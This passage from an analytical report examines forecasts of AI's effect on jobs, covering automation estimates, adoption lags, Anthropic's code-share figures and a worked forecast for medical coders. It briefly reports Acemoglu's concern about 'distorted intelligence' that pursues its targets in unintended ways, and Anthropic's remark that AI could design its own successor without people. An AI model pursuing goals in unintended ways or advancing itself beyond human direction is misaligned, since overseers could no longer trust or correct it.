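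"The Future of Employment" (2013) gave customer service representatives a 55% chance of automation and translators 38%, but graphic designers only 8%, artists and illustrators 4% and photographers 2%, on the assumption that machines would struggle with original work. This ranking is easier to check than the paper's estimate of the total share of jobs at risk. Illustrators went on to lose commissions faster than anyone else in the table. The error was in predicting what machines would be able to do, so allowing for slow adoption would not have corrected it.

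Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, made the opposite mistake in 2016 when he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists could within five years. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Rogelberg that the number of radiologists in the United States has instead risen by 10% in a decade and that there is a shortage of them. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton has since admitted he was wrong.

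Radiologists are eagerly adopting AI, as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in a keynote talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), and one reason for the growth is that faster readings increase demand for them. If a hospital had followed Hinton's advice and stopped training radiologists in 2016, it would now be short of specialists who take many years to train.

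Surveys of AI researchers did better on translation. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers in 2016 when AI would reach various milestones. The median answer for translating most texts as well as an untrained bilingual person was 2024. That was about right, since language models could translate some routine texts without help at some point after 2022. But the milestone was below professional quality, and the survey did not cover translators' jobs.

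The same researchers expected AI to beat people at every task in about 45 years, but those asked about occupations expected automating every job to take about 120. Much of that gap must come from the wording, since a job is a bundle of tasks. Still, it suggests that when asked about jobs, even specialists expect a long delay between AI being able to do work and AI affecting employment.

More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

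| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
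| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 (most forecasters) | None | None |

The errors get smaller further down the table, though the comparison is rough because the units differ. Forecasters badly underestimated test scores, moderately underestimated use and revenue, and were right about jobs. In mathematics they seem to have missed by decades. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of them.

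Todd had argued in early 2025 that AI would advance quickly, so his scoring supports his own earlier view. But he lists his misses, including a median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026 that may turn out too high. Forecasts over a shorter period also look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The median missed by as much as 20 points only on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

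### Do ability forecasts run late and job-loss forecasts early?

Recent history fits that pattern, but older history does not. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 claim that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years. In 1958, Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. An archive of wrong predictions can't show how often people were right, but these leading researchers expected the advances far too early.

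People inside AI companies still tend to predict changes too early. Todd found that anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share of merged code (code that goes into the company's products) nearer 50%. The share passed 80% by May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites a securities filing. For Anthropic alone, the forecast came true about a year late, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts it as a miss.

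By September 2026, the ledger listed five settled predictions, of which only one, an AI gold medal at the 2025 mathematical olympiad, had come true. But its editors pick the most dramatic claims, and most professional forecasters made more moderate ones. The median forecaster in Todd's comparison expected no large job losses by now and was right.

Some forecasts have also missed job losses. In 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of American translators and interpreters to keep growing, but by 2026 that number had fallen markedly. Few people remember failed forecasts of steady growth, so the famous mistakes give a one-sided picture of how forecasts fail.

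Where the pattern does hold, leaving out the lag can produce it. Suppose an adequate product arrives in 2026 and the lag is six years, so job losses begin in 2032. A forecaster who expects the product in 2028 and assumes that firms switch at once will predict job losses in 2028. Her date is two years too late for the product and four years too early for the job losses. If she then corrects only the product date, she will predict job losses in 2026, six years too early.

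Forecasts can also make job losses happen sooner. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives. In the survey, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39% had made smaller ones, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. Gartner expects many support departments to rehire, which would reverse some of these losses.

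### Decades, a small gain, or five years

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", as they do electricity and the internet. They expect the lag to be long because most of what holds AI back lies outside the laboratory: connecting it to old systems, passing on a profession's unwritten knowledge, and changing regulations. In July 2026 Narayanan said that firms and governments would get past these barriers gradually, over a couple of decades.

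Their main test is software engineering, where AI is furthest along and few laws restrict its use. They divide the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something that a person can answer for. AI now does most of the writing. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in which AI agents raised the amount of code eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%.

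Those two numbers give a rough idea of how much the rest of the job matters. If writing code made up a share s of the work and now takes an eighth of the time, output rises to 1/(1 − s + s/8) times its old level. For output to rise by 30%, s has to be about 26%. Making the writing instant would then raise releases by only 36% in total. The estimate is crude, since AI code may be longer than necessary and each release may contain more.

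The argument depends on people keeping the other 74%. Narayanan and Kapoor think they will, because once AI can make a decision for everyone, it gives no competitor an advantage, and the decisions that matter become higher-level ones. They also say that societies can require human accountability through law and professional norms. But a society can choose not to, and a firm whose rivals let AI test and release code unsupervised will feel pressure to do the same.

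They also rely on a narrow idea of job loss. They report a Federal Reserve estimate that the number of software engineers is growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI, and find this reassuring because the number is still growing. Under this report's definition of displacement, the slower growth is a loss. After ten years at that rate, there would be about 26% fewer engineers than without AI (0.97^10 is 0.74), possibly with no layoffs.

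Translation is the weakest example for the view that AI is a "normal" technology. Narayanan said in July that the number of human translators had stayed more or less stable although AI came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. The Financial Times' figures show a marked fall in that number over the last five years, and many of those still working earn about half their old rate per word. If translation is a guide, a "normal" technology can do a lot of harm to a profession while employment in it looks steady.

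In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied four numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect (about 20%), the share of those that firms would find it worthwhile to automate within the decade (about 23%), the average labour saving (27%), and labour's share of the cost (53%).

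The 27% is the average result of two experiments with early tools, one on office writing and the other Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of customer support agents. Today's systems can do more tasks and save more time on each. Doubling each of the first three numbers would raise the result eightfold, to about 5.3%. The method also leaves out anything AI makes possible for the first time, such as new products or faster science. But a 0.66% gain spread over ten years would be too small to see in yearly statistics, so the absence of a clear productivity boom by late 2026 fits both Acemoglu's estimate and a forecast of a large gain after a long lag.

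Acemoglu's latest statements are more about AI's risks than the size of its economic effects. In October 2026 he granted that current models have "impressive capabilities" but suggested that laboratories may be building "distorted intelligence", which pursues its targets in unintended ways. Gans (2026) collects the posts and replies to them in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. He reads Acemoglu as wanting to confine AI to safe uses, and objects that this would stop the experiments from which people learn what AI is good for. If governments confined AI in this way, they would lengthen the lag in every market where its use was not considered safe.

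Amodei expects a short lag and a very large effect. In 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. American unemployment was 4% in November 2026. In an essay from June 2026 he argued that large and lasting job losses may be inherent to the technology, because it copies human thinking so broadly (凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026)). Weavers who lost work to looms could move to jobs that looms couldn't do, but workers displaced by AI will have fewer jobs to move to if AI can learn those as well. He proposed wage insurance, tax breaks for firms that keep staff, and a basic income if demand for human work falls permanently.

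Anthropic's CEO also expects little disruption at first. He forecasts that AI will multiply what junior staff can do, then replace them as automation approaches 100% (Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic CEO：AI会让你效率翻倍，但总会取代你的工作*). Economic models in which a job survives until AI can do all of its tasks produce the same pattern. The small effects in today's statistics are therefore weak evidence against his forecast, but they don't support it either.

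Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he did not see a significant effect of AI on the American labour market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). McCrory was describing 2026 and Amodei was talking about the years up to 2030, so their claims are not as opposed as the headline suggests. In November Amodei was still warning that AI could replace "some" entry-level office jobs within five years, according to *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026). "Some" is a much weaker claim than "half", though the softer wording may be the newspaper's.

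In the payroll records, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen 19% behind by June 2026, 43 months after ChatGPT came out. If the gap kept widening at the same rate until May 2030, five years after Amodei's warning, it would reach about 36%. To reach half, it would have to widen clearly faster. The 19% is probably too high for the country as a whole, and AI may have caused only part of it. Still, this rough extrapolation is closer to Amodei's number than McCrory's summary would suggest, and it covers the group that Amodei was most worried about.

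### Whether old lags carry over to stronger systems

Every lag in the table comes from tools that answered questions, drew pictures or suggested replies. Firms that bought these tools had to do the remaining work of adopting them. Newer agents can write the software that connects them to a company's records, move data between systems and redraft procedures. In the earlier example of the planning office, ten people spent 3,200 hours over two years on training and redesign. If agents had done half of that work, the staff could have finished within the first year and reached full speed a year sooner.

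AI adoption can be fast. At Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code rose from low single digits in February 2025, when Claude Code came out, to more than 80% in May 2026. If the share started at 3%, a logistic curve through those points has a growth rate (k) of about 4 a year, compared with about 0.5 for the spread of AI among American firms. At Anthropic's rate, going from 10% to 90% takes little more than a year.

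Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings by its own models, that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that AI has not yet designed its own successor without people, but that this could happen sooner than most institutions expect.

Anthropic is better placed than any other company to gain from AI coding, because it makes the tool, its staff are experts, and they can test code by running it. Even there, output has grown less than the volume of code. In the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but in a poll of 130 research staff the median estimate was about four times as much work done. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* cautions that the real gain in productivity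 is unclear. By the third quarter, according to the October filing, the amount of code merged was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and line counts had become an even poorer guide to useful work.

People also still choose what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's division of the job, at least through April 2026.

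Narayanan's other main evidence comes from his team's tests of models released over about two years, which found that accuracy had risen sharply but reliability by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: general-purpose, automated, and safe to use where mistakes have serious consequences. This may be changing, since one update to Claude Fable made it much more consistent on Google's test.

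Even much better agents can't shorten a court case, a three-year outsourcing contract or the clinical trials for a new drug, which can take 10 to 15 years. Trades with few such obstacles tend to lose work early, so the remaining trades will have more obstacles on average. The lags measured so far may therefore be too short to predict the delays in those trades, even if AI would affect any given trade faster today.

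Some delays also end on a fixed date, however early the technology is ready. If a regulator will allow automated insurance decisions from 2031, job losses from them can't begin before then, whether an adequate product arrives in 2026 or 2029. The lag is at least five years in the first case and at least two in the second. Suppose a forecaster expected the product in 2029 and losses two years later. If the product arrived in 2026 and the forecaster still assumed a two-year lag, they would predict losses in 2028, at least three years too early.

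Adoption can speed up as well as stall. The CMA's view of AI as a rival to stock libraries changed within seven months. A lag taken from 2022 is therefore a starting point for a forecast. The forecaster also has to separate delays that depend on people's working hours, which AI agents can save, from delays that depend on a fixed date.

### A forecast with numbers

Suppose a state employs 10,000 medical coders, who turn doctors' notes into billing codes, and an official wants to know when AI will begin to reduce their number. She thinks an adequate product will arrive between the start of 2027 and the start of 2030, and that the number of coders will begin to fall two to ten years later. She treats every value in each range as equally likely and assumes the lag doesn't depend on when the product arrives.

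The losses could then begin at any time from 2029 to 2040, with mid-2034 in the middle. There is a four-in-five chance that they begin between early 2031 and late 2037.

To see which guess matters more, she can compare their variances. The variance of an evenly spread range is its width squared, divided by 12, which gives 9/12, or 0.75, for the arrival date and 64/12, or 5.33, for the lag. The lag therefore accounts for 88% of the total variance. The standard deviation in the table is the square root of the variance.

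| What the official learns | Width of the remaining range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 11 years | 2.5 years |
| The exact arrival date | 8 years | 2.3 years |
| The exact lag | 3 years | 0.9 years |

Perfect knowledge of AI's progress would hardly improve a forecast of its effect on hospital billing. The forecaster would learn more by asking hospitals when their billing contracts end, how old their software is and who pays for a wrong code.

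The result reverses for a trade like commissioned illustration. If the lag is between zero and one year, its variance is only 0.08, and the arrival date accounts for 90% of the uncertainty. An illustrator wondering when generators will be able to draw a whole comic should follow the technology closely.

The two guesses may also be related. If products that arrive later are stronger and need less reorganisation, late arrivals will have shorter lags, and the range of likely dates will narrow. A fixed date in the law would narrow it too, because the losses would begin around that date whenever the product arrived.

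The official cannot work out from any of this how many coders will be affected. If AI takes over half the hours and the price of coding halves, the earlier employment formula gives 29% fewer jobs when demand elasticity is 0.5 and 41% more when it is 1.5. Even if she knew the exact year, she would not know whether to plan for 2,900 people who need other work or for 4,100 new recruits.
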